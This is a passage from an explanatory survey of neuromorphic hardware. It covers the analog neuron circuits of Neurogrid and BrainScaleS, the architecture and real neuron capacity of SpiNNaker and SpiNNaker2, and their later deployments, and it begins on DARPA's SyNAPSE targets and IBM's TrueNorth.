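CAM-Brain reduced the neuron to a counter so that a digital chip could update it quickly. Neurogrid, at Stanford University, and BrainScaleS, at Heidelberg University, instead gave each neuron its own analog circuit, whose voltage rises and falls like that across a nerve cell's membrane. Neurogrid runs in real time and draws a few watts. BrainScaleS runs about 10,000 times faster than biological neurons, and a module with nearly 200,000 neuron circuits can draw up to 2 kilowatts.

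### A circuit that follows the neuron's equation

The leaky integrate-and-fire model already describes the membrane as an electrical circuit, so an engineer can build it from a real capacitor and a few transistors. Suppose the capacitor has capacitance $C$ and voltage $V$. One transistor circuit drains it through a conductance $g$ (the inverse of a resistance), while the synapse circuits feed in a current $I$. Conservation of charge then requires

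$$C\frac{dV}{dt} = -g\,(V - V_{\text{rest}}) + I$$

Dividing by $g$ gives the leaky integrate-and-fire equation, with a time constant of $C/g$. The circuit's voltage follows this equation continuously, so measuring it gives the solution, whereas a digital machine has to calculate each new voltage from the previous one. When the voltage crosses a threshold, another circuit sends a digital pulse and connects the capacitor to the reset voltage.

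The circuit's voltages are scaled and shifted versions of the biological ones. *Neuromorphic Hardware In The Loop* (Schmitt, Klähn and colleagues, 2017) describes a BrainScaleS experiment that converted each biological membrane voltage to a circuit voltage by multiplying it by 20 and adding 1.8 volts. A resting voltage of −40 millivolts became 1 volt, and a threshold of −37.5 millivolts became 1.05 volts.

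Designers set the speed through the capacitance $C$ and the leak conductance $g$. A capacitor of 2 picofarads with a leak of 1 microsiemens has a time constant of 2 microseconds, 10,000 times shorter than a biological value of 20 milliseconds. To run in real time with the same capacitor, the circuit would need a leak 10,000 times weaker. The resulting tiny currents save power, but they depend strongly on temperature and on small differences between transistors. Fast circuits can also use smaller capacitors, so more circuits fit on a chip.

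BrainScaleS extends the basic neuron model with one current that sharpens the start of a spike and another that makes the neuron fire less readily after repeated spikes. Neurogrid extends it by modeling the cell body and a dendrite separately. Both machines send spikes between neurons as digital signals.

### Neurogrid's shared dendrites

Kwabena Boahen's group at Stanford had Neurogrid running in late 2009. Its circuit board holds 16 chips, each with a grid of 256 by 256 neurons, for a total of 1,048,576 neurons. To give each neuron thousands of connections without storing billions of weights, the group made neighbouring neurons share a dendrite.

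In the brain, the dendrites of neighbouring neurons overlap. Neurogrid imitates this overlap with a resistive sheet that spans the neurons on a chip. A spike delivered to one point injects a current that spreads through the sheet and weakens exponentially with distance, so it affects a disc of neurons. *Neurogrid simulates cortical cell-types, active dendrites, and top-down attention* (Benjamin, 2021) gives an example in which a spike goes to ten columns of cortex and, in each column, affects a hundred neurons in each of five layers. That makes 5,000 connections per neuron, or 5.2 billion for the whole machine, close to the six billion usually quoted for Neurogrid.

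Neurogrid's main wiring table takes 32 megabytes, whereas six billion separate 4-byte weights would fill 24 gigabytes. But neighbouring neurons receive nearly the same input, and nobody can adjust the six billion connections individually. This makes Neurogrid a poor fit for a network that has to learn each weight separately, though it suits models of cortex in which nearby cells have similar inputs.

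In the largest test that Benjamin describes, a million neurons inhibited one another, each acting on its own layer and the three nearest layers on either side. They settled into a shared rhythm of 3.7 waves a second, although a typical neuron fired only about once every nine waves. The published total of 8 billion connections matches a million neurons times the roughly 8,000 neighbours that supply half of each neuron's inhibition. Because the current fades gradually with distance, a different cut-off would give a different total.

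If "a few watts" means three, this network used about 0.9 nanojoules per synaptic event. Its neurons fired only 0.42 times per second on average, so a more active network would probably have used less energy per event. In other tests, single Neurogrid neurons closely reproduced the spike times of four types of cortical cell.

### The uncut wafer

Manufacturers print many chips on one disc of silicon, called a wafer, then cut them apart and throw away the faulty ones. Wafer-scale integration leaves the wafer whole and wires the chips together on it, which avoids the bottleneck of pins between chips.

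Schmidt, Montes and colleagues (2023), in *From Clean Room to Machine Room*, describe how this works for BrainScaleS. After manufacture, a 20-centimetre wafer gets an extra layer of metal with about 160,000 connections across the borders between chips. The wafer goes into a module half a metre square, where 48 boards with FPGAs connect it to ordinary computers. Each board serves eight chips, so the module uses 384 of the roughly 500 on the wafer. The circuit board couldn't reach the others, which are near the edge. (*DarwinWafer* gets its dense wiring differently: *DarwinWafer* (2025) reports 64 separately made chips mounted on a wafer-sized silicon base.)

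Sources disagree about the number of synapses on a wafer. Multiplying the number of chips by the neuron circuits on each chip and the synapses on each circuit gives

$$384 \times 512 \times 220 = 43{,}253{,}760$$

Schmitt and colleagues give exactly this number. But Vogginger, Thanasoulis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Off-wafer Pulse Communication in BrainScaleS Neuromorphic System*, give 44 × 10⁷, or 440 million, which is almost certainly a mistake for 44 × 10⁶. An older description in Neuroscience News' *Scientists Create Circuit Board Modeled on the Human Brain* has 224 synapses per neuron instead of 220, which would make the total 44.0 million.

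### No two neurons alike

Because the wafer is left whole, bad chips can't be removed. Before the extra wiring went on, the Heidelberg group tested two wafers and found no digital errors in 93 percent of the chips. At that rate, if faults occur independently, the chance that all 384 chips on a wafer are free of errors is less than one in a trillion. The designers therefore gave BrainScaleS spare routes and software that keeps a list of faulty parts to avoid.

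Working circuits also differ from one another because no two transistors are exactly alike. A slightly weak transistor in a digital chip still produces a clean 0 or 1, but in an analog neuron it changes the time constant or the threshold. To correct this, the group runs each neuron with a range of settings, measures its voltage and works out which setting gives the desired behaviour. On a typical wafer, Schmidt and colleagues excluded 14.6 percent of the neurons they considered, mostly because calibration failed, leaving about 163,000.

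Calibration leaves some variation. Each chip stores 12,384 analog settings as electric charge, and the values differ slightly each time they are rewritten. Synapses are even harder to calibrate because the equipment could record only 12 neurons at once, so the group settled for an average calibration of synaptic weights across the wafer. Schmitt and colleagues report that the membrane time constant still varies by about 10 percent after calibration. Neurogrid's circuit parameters also vary by about 10 percent.

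One solution is to train the network on the imperfect hardware itself. Schmitt and colleagues first trained a conventional software network to tell apart five handwritten digits in 10-by-10-pixel images. It had 100 input neurons, two layers of 15 neurons each and five outputs, and classified 97 percent of the test images correctly. When they copied its weights to the wafer, accuracy fell to about 72 percent.

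They then continued training with the chip in the loop. The wafer processed a batch of images while a computer recorded how often each neuron fired. The computer calculated new weights as if those firing rates had come from the software network, and loaded them onto the wafer. After several tens of rounds, accuracy was back up to 95 percent. The corrections only had to be roughly in the right direction, which is encouraging because nobody knows the exact behaviour of every circuit.

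The result held across 130 runs with different circuits and starting weights. But the network had only 135 neurons, and the paper left open whether the method would work for larger networks and harder data. Weights trained this way also compensate for the faults of particular circuits, so another wafer would need its own training.

For the next generation, BrainScaleS-2, the designers stored the settings digitally and gave each neuron circuit its own means of measurement, so that they could calibrate many neurons at once. The Stanford group later designed a chip, Braindrop, so that programmers wouldn't have to deal with temperature or differences between neurons.

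### Wiring that software can't stretch

Analog neurons can't be time-multiplexed because each neuron's circuit is in continuous use. Every additional neuron therefore needs more silicon, as does every additional synapse on BrainScaleS. Joining neuron circuits to give each neuron more synapses reduces the number of neurons available.

In 2023, Schmidt and colleagues used a BrainScaleS wafer to run a chain of 190 groups of 100 neurons, with each group exciting the next. A burst of spikes travelled the whole chain in 60 microseconds, equivalent to 0.6 seconds of biological time. They called it the largest spiking network yet run with analog components and individual synapses, a category that excludes Neurogrid because its synapses are shared. The network's 19,000 neurons were about a tenth of the number of circuits on the wafer, because each neuron used four circuits and some chips were faulty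 or couldn't hold a whole group.

Cortex is much harder to lay out than a chain, in which each group of neurons connects only to the next. Schmidt, Grübl and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating the Advantages of Analog Wafer-Scale Neuromorphic Hardware*, used a standard model of a patch of cortex with 80,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. To fit it on a wafer, they cut it to 7,712 neurons and 2.4 million synapses, and strengthened the remaining synapses to make up for the lost input.

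Better software could not have avoided most of this reduction. The original model has an average of 3,750 synapses per neuron, so each neuron would need 18 circuits. A wafer without defects has enough circuits for about 11,000 such neurons, and seven wafers would be needed to supply 300 million synapses. The wiring between chips also limits the network, because a connection can't be made if all the wires along its path are taken.

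The smaller network still behaved much like its software counterpart, and it covered more than a year of biological time in 53 minutes. Schmidt and colleagues calculated that it processed 162 billion synaptic events a second, over eight times the rate of the next fastest system in their comparison, using at most 12 nanojoules per event. The synapses did not learn during the run, so the run mainly showed that the network and the machine were stable. A year of learning or development would be a more interesting experiment, and would benefit most from such speed.

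The designers suggest using analog hardware alongside ordinary simulation. Researchers would try out different networks in software, then use the wafer for long runs or for repeated runs with different settings. The designers also note that the wafer uses a manufacturing process from 1999, and that newer processes would leave room for more flexible circuits. Because all the neurons work in parallel, adding more doesn't slow the machine down.

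### The cost of running 10,000 times faster

A network that runs 10,000 times faster also produces spikes 10,000 times faster. The wiring on the wafer can carry many of them, but the links to the outside can carry far fewer. Vogginger and colleagues found that a single chip could receive 17.8 million spikes a second and send out 25 million, which in biological time is only 1,780 and 2,500 a second. The outgoing link can therefore carry about five spikes per second of biological time for each of the chip's 512 neuron circuits.

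To test the links with realistic traffic, they simulated 500 neurons in software, each firing an average of 40 spikes a second, and sent the spikes to the wafer and back. With 15 neurons assigned to each chip, almost no spikes were lost. With 20 neurons, 3 percent were lost, and with 40 neurons, 12.9 percent were lost and the network's activity was badly distorted. The paper appeared in March 2026, but the measurements date from 2016, when the analog neurons were not yet reliable enough for this test.

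The paper concludes that the links are adequate if users spread the input over enough chips, and suggests keeping average traffic below half of the maximum. It also identifies a fault in one part of the design; fixing it could raise the input rate to 25 million spikes a second. The limits of the links matter for recording a large network, feeding it data or spreading it over several wafers, but they don't affect spikes that stay on the wafer.

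Short experiments also lose most of the benefit of the wafer's speed. Ten seconds of biological time take a millisecond on the wafer, but changing the weights, sending the input and running the network take about ten seconds altogether, according to Schmidt and colleagues. The initial set-up takes another minute.

BrainScaleS-2 runs only about 1,000 times faster than biology, which makes delays between chips easier to tolerate. Ilmberger and Schemmel (2025), in *The BrainScaleS-2 multi-chip system*, linked four of its chips through FPGAs and measured delays of 0.9 to 1.3 microseconds. That is about a millisecond of biological time, or roughly a tenth of a typical membrane time constant. At the speed of the first machine, the same delay would have been about as long as the time constant, and spikes that should arrive together could arrive at different times. Users can slow the neurons further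 if a network is sensitive to delay.

### What three European programmes planned and built

The European Union paid for the Heidelberg work through a series of programmes. FACETS ran from 2005 to 2009, and a project also called BrainScaleS ran from 2011 to 2015. The Human Brain Project, which began in 2013, also supported the SpiNNaker machine in Manchester.

Hardware was only one part of the Human Brain Project. Its founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, wanted to simulate an entire human brain within about a decade, and early plans put the cost at more than €1 billion. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the project's narrow focus and management. The project got new leadership and turned towards shared databases, software and computing services. It ended in 2023 after spending about €600 million, without having simulated a whole human brain. One lasting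 result is EBRAINS, an online platform that lets researchers around the world run experiments on the Heidelberg wafers.

By 2017 the Heidelberg machine room had 20 wafer modules in five racks. Together they have 3.9 million neuron circuits and 865 million synapses, but the chain and the cortex model each ran on a single wafer. The boards have connectors for linking wafers. When Vogginger and colleagues discussed multi-wafer experiments, they cited a proposed network for such experiments and a later demonstration on BrainScaleS-2 chips, but no large network running on many wafers at once.

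Schemmel, Billaudelle and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerated Analog Neuromorphic Computing*, wrote that the final version of BrainScaleS-2 should run experiments across several hundred wafers. They began the new design mainly because synapses on the first BrainScaleS machine could learn by only one inflexible rule, based on spike timing. The new chips contain small digital processors that can apply many different learning rules while the analog neurons run.

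So far the system is much smaller than its predecessor. Each chip has 512 neurons and 131,072 synapses, so the four chips that Ilmberger and Schemmel linked in 2025 had 2,048 neurons in total. A full case is designed to hold 24 chips. A rack of 120 chips would have about 15 million synapses and 61,000 neurons, less than a third as many neurons as one of the old wafers. The group reused FPGA boards from the first machine to save money, and 24 of these boards draw about 400 watts, more than ten times as much as the neuromorphic chips. Ilmberger and Schemmel attribute the low density to this reuse and to earlier design choices, not to any basic limit of the architecture. They expect direct links between chips to help.

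Five hundred BrainScaleS wafers of the first kind would have 98 million neuron circuits, less than a tenth of a billion. Reaching a billion would take about 5,100 wafers and up to 10 megawatts, with only 220 synapses per neuron. With 14,080 synapses per neuron, the most that BrainScaleS allows, it would take about 326,000 wafers. Because the circuits run 10,000 times faster than biology, 10 megawatts is only about a kilojoule for each simulated second, but somebody would still have to build, calibrate and connect all those wafers. Neurogrid would need 954 boards, which at three watts each would draw less than 3 kilowatts, but its synapses would not be individually adjustable.

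## SpiNNaker: a million processors for a billion neurons

SpiNNaker, a computer at the University of Manchester, simulates neurons in software, unlike the analog machines, which build them as circuits. It stores each neuron as a set of numbers in memory, and about a million small processors update these numbers. The name is short for Spiking Neural Network Architecture. Steve Furber, who had earlier helped design the first ARM processor, conceived the machine to model up to a billion neurons in real time, about one percent of the number in a human brain.

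SpiNNaker reached its planned million processors in 2018. But detailed models of cortex have needed so many processors per neuron that the whole machine could hold only about 15 million neurons at the same density. The Dresden installation of its successor, SpiNNaker2, has a nominal capacity of 5 billion neurons, but most known uses of SpiNNaker2 are in machine learning and scientific computing.

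### Twelve years to a million cores

Construction began in 2006, and the finished machine had cost £15 million and taken 20 years from conception, according to the University of Manchester's *'Human brain' supercomputer with 1 million processors switched on for first time*. Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council paid for most of the development, and the Human Brain Project supported the software, according to the University's *Manchester plays vital role in billion-Euro 'Human Brain Project'*. Outside users could access half a million processor cores from April 2016. The full million followed in November 2018, by Furber's account.

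Furber said at the switch-on that a million cores in one computer had always been the ultimate objective. The University of Manchester was more cautious about neurons, describing a billion as the number the builders "eventually aim" to model and the new machine as a step closer.

### The path of one spike

A SpiNNaker chip has 18 ARM cores, small processors of a type common in mobile phones. Each runs at 200 megahertz and has 64 kilobytes of its own memory for data. The cores on a chip also share 128 megabytes of slower memory. According to *Neuromorphic Processing and Sensing* (2020), typically 16 cores do the modelling, one monitors the chip and one is a spare.

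Each core keeps the state of its neurons in its own memory and normally updates all of them once a millisecond. Programmers write the neuron model in C, so they can replace the leaky integrate-and-fire equation with another model without changing the hardware. *Beyond LIF Neurons on Neuromorphic Hardware* notes that the cores have no circuits for floating-point arithmetic, which restricts most variables to 32-bit numbers with a fixed number of binary digits after the point.

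When a neuron crosses its threshold, the core sends out a packet of 40 bits, 32 of which identify the neuron. The chip's router looks up the neuron in a table that lists which of the six links to neighbouring chips should carry the packet and which cores on the same chip should get it. The router makes a copy for each, and the routers on the neighbouring chips do the same. A single packet can therefore travel most of the way towards several distant targets and be copied only where their routes divide, much as a nerve fibre branches.

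*Synapse-Centric Mapping of Cortical Models to the SpiNNaker Neuromorphic Architecture* (Knight and Furber, 2016) describes how the receiving core uses the sending neuron's number to fetch a row of data from the chip's shared memory. The row lists that neuron's synapses onto the core's own neurons. A separate circuit copies the row, so the processor can do other work during the copy.

The core adds each weight in the row to a ring buffer, a circular set of slots for the coming time steps. If a synapse has a delay of three milliseconds, its weight goes three slots ahead. When the simulation reaches that slot, the core adds the accumulated weights to the target neuron's input and updates the neuron. If the neuron then crosses its threshold, the core sends a new packet.

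SpiNNaker updates neurons on a regular clock but processes a synapse only when a spike arrives at it. A core couldn't update every synapse each millisecond, because the connection to the shared memory is too slow to read all the weights in that time.

The million cores run without a central clock to keep them in step. *SpiNNaker 2* (2019) explains the principle as letting time model itself, meaning that the simulation keeps pace with biology if every core exchanges spikes once a millisecond. No core has to wait for the slowest one, but each must finish its work before the millisecond ends. Users who give a core too much work have to move some of its neurons to other cores or slow down the whole simulation.

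Software called SpiNNTools divides the work among the cores. A user describes groups of neurons and their connections in Python, and the program splits each group into pieces that a core can handle, as *SpiNNTools* (2018) explains. According to the University of Manchester's *Modelling the Human Brain* (2023), the cores run without an operating system to protect their memory, so a faulty program can overwrite another core's data. Only two people worked on this software when the Human Brain Project began.

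### Why a thousand neurons per core was too many

The full machine has 1,200 boards with 48 chips each:

$$1{,}200 \times 48 = 57{,}600 \text{ chips}, \qquad 57{,}600 \times 18 = 1{,}036{,}800 \text{ cores}$$

A billion neurons would mean 965 per core, or 1,085 if only 16 cores on each chip do the modelling. The designers assumed 1,000 per core. They expected each neuron to have about 1,000 synapses, each receiving 10 spikes a second, as in the middle case of the budget for a billion neurons.

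The machine had enough memory for that plan. At 128 megabytes per chip, it has 7.4 terabytes of shared memory, or about 7 kilobytes for each of a billion neurons. A thousand synapses at 4 bytes each take up 4 kilobytes. But Knight and Furber put the average for cortical neurons at about 8,000 synapses, which would take up 32 kilobytes. A billion such neurons would need more than four times the machine's total memory.

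Processing time is a tighter limit. Knight and Furber measured about 181 clock cycles to update a neuron and 21 to process a synaptic event. With 200 million cycles a second and 1,000 updates per neuron, the most neurons that one core can run in real time is roughly

$$n = \frac{200{,}000{,}000}{181 \times 1{,}000 + 21\,s}$$

where $s$ is the number of spikes that each neuron receives per second. The designers' assumptions give $s = 10{,}000$ and a maximum of about 510 neurons. So even if the brain had been as simple as they assumed, the software of 2016 could have handled only about half of the intended number.

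For a cortical neuron with 8,000 synapses, each carrying three spikes a second, $s$ is 24,000 and the maximum drops to about 290. The software typically used 256.

Real wiring lowers the number further because a core does a fixed amount of work for every packet, however few synapses the packet activates. If a core has 256 neurons and one in five of them receives input from the neuron that fired, the packet activates only about 51 synapses. In tests of a single core, the rate fell from 6 million synaptic events a second with full connectivity to 3.6 million at 20 percent, which is enough for 150 cortical neurons. Moving neurons to other cores reduces the load on each core, but each packet then activates fewer synapses per core, so the fixed work takes up a larger share of the total.

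Shorter time steps and learning also reduce the number of neurons a core can simulate. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, a core could simulate at most 70 neurons, and it couldn't run the test in real time at 10 percent connectivity. When synapses change their weights according to the timing of spikes, Knight and Furber's formula gives 49 neurons per core. They proposed having some cores handle only synapses, and fitted four times as many neurons per core in a test with 8,000 learning synapses per neuron.

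In *Real-time cortical simulation on neuromorphic hardware*, Rhodes, Peres and colleagues (2019) also gave different jobs to different cores. They were the first to run the standard model of a patch of cortex at full size, about 77,000 neurons, in real time on any machine. The simulation used 4,840 cores on 318 chips, with only about 16 neurons per core.

The table below compares these densities with the 80 neurons per core in the earlier, slower run of the same model, and with a rule of thumb in *Scalability in Neural Control of Musculoskeletal Robots* (2016) that a chip can handle 10,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. The totals assume 16 modelling cores per chip.

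| Case | Neurons per core | Total for the full machine |
|---|---|---|
| Designers' assumption | 1,000 | 922 million |
| Rule of thumb for simple neurons | 625 | 576 million |
| Typical setting in the 2016 software | 256 | 236 million |
| Cortex model, 20 times slower than real time | 80 | 74 million |
| Best result with 0.1-millisecond steps | 70 | 65 million |
| Estimate for learning synapses | 49 | 45 million |
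| Cortex model in real time | 16 | 15 million |

These numbers all refer to the same hardware. A billion is a fair estimate of its capacity if the neurons are very simple, with few synapses and little activity. *Neuromorphic hardware for sustainable AI data centers* (2024) presents the figure in roughly this way and warns that it depends on the neuron model. To simulate realistic cortex in real time, the machine would have to be almost 70 times as large.

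### The largest networks

Early prototypes with about a thousand processors ran a model of the part of a rat's cortex that handles signals from the whiskers. Sharp, Petersen and Furber report in *Real-Time Million-Synapse Simulation of Rat Barrel Cortex* that the model had 50,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Knight and Furber say the same model had 50 million neurons, almost certainly confusing the number of neurons with the number of synapses.

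The cortex model of about 80,000 neurons was the largest run on SpiNNaker when *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker* appeared in 2018. According to the University of Manchester, by 2023 users had run a model of several connected areas of cortex that took up nearly half of the million-core machine, but the university gave no neuron count. If this was the widely used model of the macaque's visual cortex at full size, it had about 4 million neurons, or around eight per core. Nobody seems to have published a run with close to a billion neurons.

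Most users had smaller jobs. Researchers simulated the basal ganglia, deep brain structures affected by Parkinson's disease, and used SpiNNaker to steer a small robot towards objects it could see. In *SpiNNaker2*, Gonzalez, Huang and colleagues (2024) count more than 60 research groups in 23 countries using the first generation. Being able to change the neuron model in software was probably more useful to these groups than a larger machine. It also let researchers test the cortex model without cutting out most of its synapses, which the Heidelberg group had to do to fit the model on a wafer.

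### SpiNNaker2 and the step to 5 billion

Manchester and TU Dresden began developing a second chip in 2013 within the Human Brain Project. The 2019 plan was for ten times as many cores in the same power budget. Much of the improvement came from switching from the first chip's 130-nanometre manufacturing process to a 22-nanometre one, which fits far more transistors into the same area.

Each SpiNNaker2 chip has 152 ARM cores and 2 gigabytes of external memory. It keeps the packet routers and six links of the original, but packets can carry up to 128 bits of extra data. Each core can lower its voltage and clock speed when its workload is light. The designers also added circuits for operations that had been slow in software: exponentials, logarithms, random numbers and matrix multiplication. The first three help with detailed neuron models, while matrix multiplication is the main operation in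 conventional neural networks.

The company SpiNNcloud, which grew out of the Dresden group, sells the machines. In eeNews Europe's *World's largest neuromorphic supercomputer aims at 10bn neurons*, its co-chief executive Hector Gonzalez explained the neuron count as 1,000 for each core. The sizes follow by multiplication:

| System | Boards | Chips | Cores | Neurons at 1,000 per core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
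| One board | 1 | 48 | 7,296 | 7.3 million |
| One rack | 90 | 4,320 | 656,640 | 657 million |
| Dresden, eight racks | 720 | 34,560 | 5,253,120 | 5.3 billion |
| Largest system on offer | 1,440 | 69,120 | 10,506,240 | 10.5 billion |

The largest system would be twice the size of the one in Dresden. Gonzalez said that routing and the need to finish every update within a millisecond prevented the company from offering anything bigger.

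These totals again assume 1,000 neurons per core, which the first machine never reached with detailed models. The newer cores are more capable, so the assumption may be more accurate this time, but it needs to be tested on a realistic network. Dresden's 69 terabytes of memory give each neuron about 13 kilobytes, enough for some 3,300 synapses of 4 bytes, which is still too few for cortex.

When the Dresden machine opened, Furber said in TU Dresden's *Milestone for energy-efficient AI systems* (2025) that it had more than five times as many neurons as the first generation. The number of cores increased by the same ratio, so the comparison doesn't show that anyone had run a network five times as large.

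### Where the machines are

The Dresden machine took longer than planned. According to the project page *Deployment of the SpiNNaker2 Neuromorphic Supercomputer*, the first working chips date from 2021 and 2022, and the full system was expected by mid-2024. TU Dresden inaugurated the first components in April 2024 (TU Dresden, 2024), and the machine went into operation a year later with 35,000 chips and over 5 million cores. The European Regional Development Fund and the state of Saxony paid for it.

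Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory that works on nuclear weapons, received its 24-board system in March 2025. The system has 175,000 cores (Blocks and Files, 2025). Sandia's *Advancing neuromorphic computing at the Neural Exploration and Research Lab* puts the system's capacity at 175 million neurons, again 1,000 per core.

The published core and neuron counts for Leipzig University's machine are inconsistent. Silicon Saxony's *SpiNNcloud Expands in Germany with Leipzig University AI and HPC System* (2025) announced a machine with around 650,000 cores and mentioned 10.5 billion neurons. BeBeez's *SpiNNcloud to deploy world's largest neuromorphic supercomputer at Leipzig University* (2025) gave 656,640 cores, one full rack, and repeated the neuron count. Leipzig would have twice as many neurons as Dresden on an eighth of the cores, or 16,000 neurons per core. But 10.5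 billion is exactly SpiNNcloud's total for its largest system, so somebody probably copied it from a product description. At the usual 1,000 neurons per core, Leipzig would have 657 million.

Grimm (2025) reported in *Inspired by the brain* that the Leipzig machine started work in October 2025 with about €4 million in public funding. A month later, SpiNNcloud (2025) announced a system with capacity for over 393 million neurons for THOR, a shared US facility for neuromorphic research. That capacity is consistent with 54 boards, which would have 393,984 cores.

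The latest large installation, JUBIS at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany, has 656,640 cores, the same number as Leipzig's system (Peddie, 2026, *Sparxity brings sparse computing to Jülich*). By December 2026 SpiNNcloud, now called Sparxity, reported that it had built 70,000 chips and deployed 12 racks, and that it had 30 customers and $90 million in funding (Peddie, 2026, *Sparxity sells brain-inspired sparse AI systems*).

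| Site | In use or announced | Cores | Neurons at 1,000 per core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dresden | In operation April 2025 | Over 5 million | About 5 billion |
| Sandia | Delivered March 2025 | 175,000 | 175 million |
| Leipzig | In operation October 2025 | 656,640 | 657 million |
| THOR | Announced November 2025 | About 394,000 | 394 million |
| Jülich | Installation announced October 2026 | 656,640 | 657 million |

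Only the Dresden machine has a nominal capacity above a billion neurons. The others are separate computers, so their combined neuron count would not be the size of a network that anyone could run.

### What runs on SpiNNaker2

The examples that Gonzalez and colleagues published in 2024 all ran on single chips. In one, a prototype chip learned to recognise handwritten digits with a network of 410 neurons and 1.3 percent of the possible connections. The training method kept removing unimportant connections and trying new ones at random. The network classified 96.6 percent of the digits correctly and fitted into 64 kilobytes. Training took about as long as on a desktop processor but used roughly a hundredth of the energy.

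Another network recognised hand gestures using 128 cores of a SpiNNaker2 chip. Its units sent signals only when they had new information, and it used less energy per step than either of two graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI. The comparison favoured SpiNNaker2 because the network processed one example at a time. GPUs become more efficient when they process many examples together, whereas SpiNNaker2's energy use per step stayed the same. The advantage is therefore most useful for tasks like controlling a robot, which has to respond to each input as it arrives.

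The chip can also train spiking networks. Conventional training works backwards from the error in a network's output to find how each weight contributed to it. *Event-based backpropagation on the neuromorphic platform SpiNNaker2* (2024) applies this method to spikes. Packets first carry spikes forward through the network, then travel the same routes in reverse with error values in their extra data. Gonzalez and colleagues called their version, which has a single hidden layer, a proof of concept. It is good evidence that the packet network can do more than deliver spikes, but it doesn't show how well training would work across thousands of chips.

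The large installations are also used for work other than simulating neurons. Sandia National Laboratories first used its machine to calculate how heat flows through objects of different shapes and materials. The method follows many imaginary particles as they take random steps, which suits a machine with many small processors and built-in random number generators. The US nuclear weapons programme paid for the system, and Sandia's *Brain-based computing for ND solutions* lists vehicle design, turbulence and chemical reactions as further applications.

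In Leipzig the main job is drug discovery. Researchers want to predict protein structures and screen large numbers of molecules, and are looking for a drug that acts on a receptor involved in metabolic disease. Screening can use many small neural networks at once, so it doesn't require one network to span the machine. Jens Meiler, who leads the work, told Grimm that the group hopes for a 10,000-fold speed-up once it has adapted its algorithms to the hardware, but that software is still to be written and the speed-up has not been measured.

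Sandia credits the chips with 18 times the efficiency of GPUs, while Grimm writes that the Leipzig platform needs about 18 times less power than standard high-performance computers. These are different comparisons, and neither Sandia nor Grimm specifies the task used to calculate the figure.

### From modelling brains to skipping zeros

In 2018, Furber described the first machine as a computer for real-time brain modelling. The title of the 2019 plan for its successor included the phrase "Brain Simulation and Machine Learning", but the title of Gonzalez and colleagues' 2024 paper mentioned only machine learning. In 2025, TU Dresden presented the finished successor as a milestone for energy-efficient AI.

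The company went further on 28 October 2026, when it changed its name from SpiNNcloud to Sparxity and began describing its product as "sparse-native" computing (Sparxity, 2026). In a sparse calculation, most of the values are zero, so a machine can save work by skipping them. Event-driven hardware skips silent neurons in the same way, and the company now applies the idea to AI models and scientific calculations that have no spikes. Peddie describes the change as an expansion from neuromorphic computing into AI inference, the running of trained models.

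Gonzalez and colleagues give a technical argument for moving in this direction. GPUs run dense networks well, meaning networks in which nearly every unit takes part in every calculation, so researchers develop dense networks and manufacturers build more hardware for them. They argue that this cycle may have led researchers to overlook more efficient combinations of hardware and algorithms. This is a reasonable explanation of why an alternative might exist, but it doesn't show that SpiNNaker2 is a good one. They also concede that it has been hard to get spiking networks to match the best conventional networks on standard tests.

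The company also had practical reasons to change its market, since far more customers want to run AI models or screen drugs than simulate a cortex. The cores can run any program, so neuroscientists could change their neuron models and the company could switch markets without designing a new chip.

Gonzalez said in 2024 that the company was very interested in brain models whose connections make them hard to run elsewhere. In a June 2025 talk, *The SpiNNaker2 neuromorphic system for large-scale brain simulation and energy-efficient AI*, Vogginger said that the Dresden machine "will allow" real-time simulation of up to 5 billion neurons. Nobody appears to have published such a simulation since.

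## SyNAPSE and TrueNorth: a ten-billion-neuron target and what IBM built

SpiNNaker's processors can run almost any neuron model, but the first machine used at least 11 nanojoules per synaptic event. IBM's TrueNorth chip, announced in August 2014, has a single neuron model built into its circuits and uses roughly 26 picojoules, about 400 times less. It holds a million neurons with 256 synapses each.

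DARPA, the research agency of the US military, paid for much of the work through a programme called SyNAPSE, short for Systems of Neuromorphic Adaptive Plastic Scalable Electronics. Sources usually give its goal as a machine with 10 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. The largest TrueNorth system had 128 million neurons, and IBM's next brain-inspired chip, NorthPole, has no spiking neurons.

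### The targets in DARPA's documents

DARPA opened the SyNAPSE programme in April 2008 to develop electronics "scalable to biological levels", according to the programme description quoted in *SyNAPSE* (Modha, 2008). Dharmendra Modha went on to lead IBM's team. DARPA estimated that programmable machines were a million to a billion times less efficient than animals in complex, real-world surroundings. It attributed this partly to the need for people to write the algorithms, whereas a brain learns what it needs from its environment.

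DARPA gave no neuron count in this description and didn't claim that a bigger machine would be more intelligent. In its yearly budget requests, the agency came closer to assuming this, because it set targets in neurons and synapses and matched them to animals. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2011) includes a plan for virtual test environments suited to the abilities of small and medium-sized mammals. The eventual purpose was to control robots in jobs that only humans could do.

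DARPA's *Exhibit R-2* (2012) lists the stages:

| Fiscal year | Target |
|---|---|
| 2011 | Specify a manufacturing process for 1 million neurons and 10 billion synapses per square centimetre |
| 2012 | Design and validate hardware with about 1 million neurons and 10 billion synapses, and simulate a network of that size on tasks like those given to mice |
| 2013 | Make chips with 1 million neurons, and design a first multi-chip system with about 100 million |

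A mouse has 71 million neurons, so the second stage's target was mouse-like behaviour from about one seventieth as many neurons. In 2011 DARPA also reported that it had tools to design systems of 100 billion neurons, more than a human brain has, but it never scheduled one to be built.

The figure of 10 billion neurons comes from IBM. Scientific American's *Brain-Inspired Computing Reaches a New Milestone* describes the ultimate goal of IBM and its partners as a shoebox-sized computer with 10 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, drawing one kilowatt. In 2013, IBM had said the volume would be under two litres. The SyNAPSE entries in DARPA's budget requests of 2011 to 2014 do not include these numbers.

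The ten-billion-neuron target probably goes back to IBM's plan for the programme's last phase, which combined a robot controlled by hardware with about 100 million neurons and a simulation of around 10 billion, called a "human level design". HRL Laboratories, a Californian company that led a second SyNAPSE team, also described later phases with about 100 million neurons and a trillion synapses, according to Nanowerk's *Pioneering research to develop electronics that function like biological brains* (2008). So 10 billion was the goal for the simulation, and the planned hardware had about a hundredth as many neurons.

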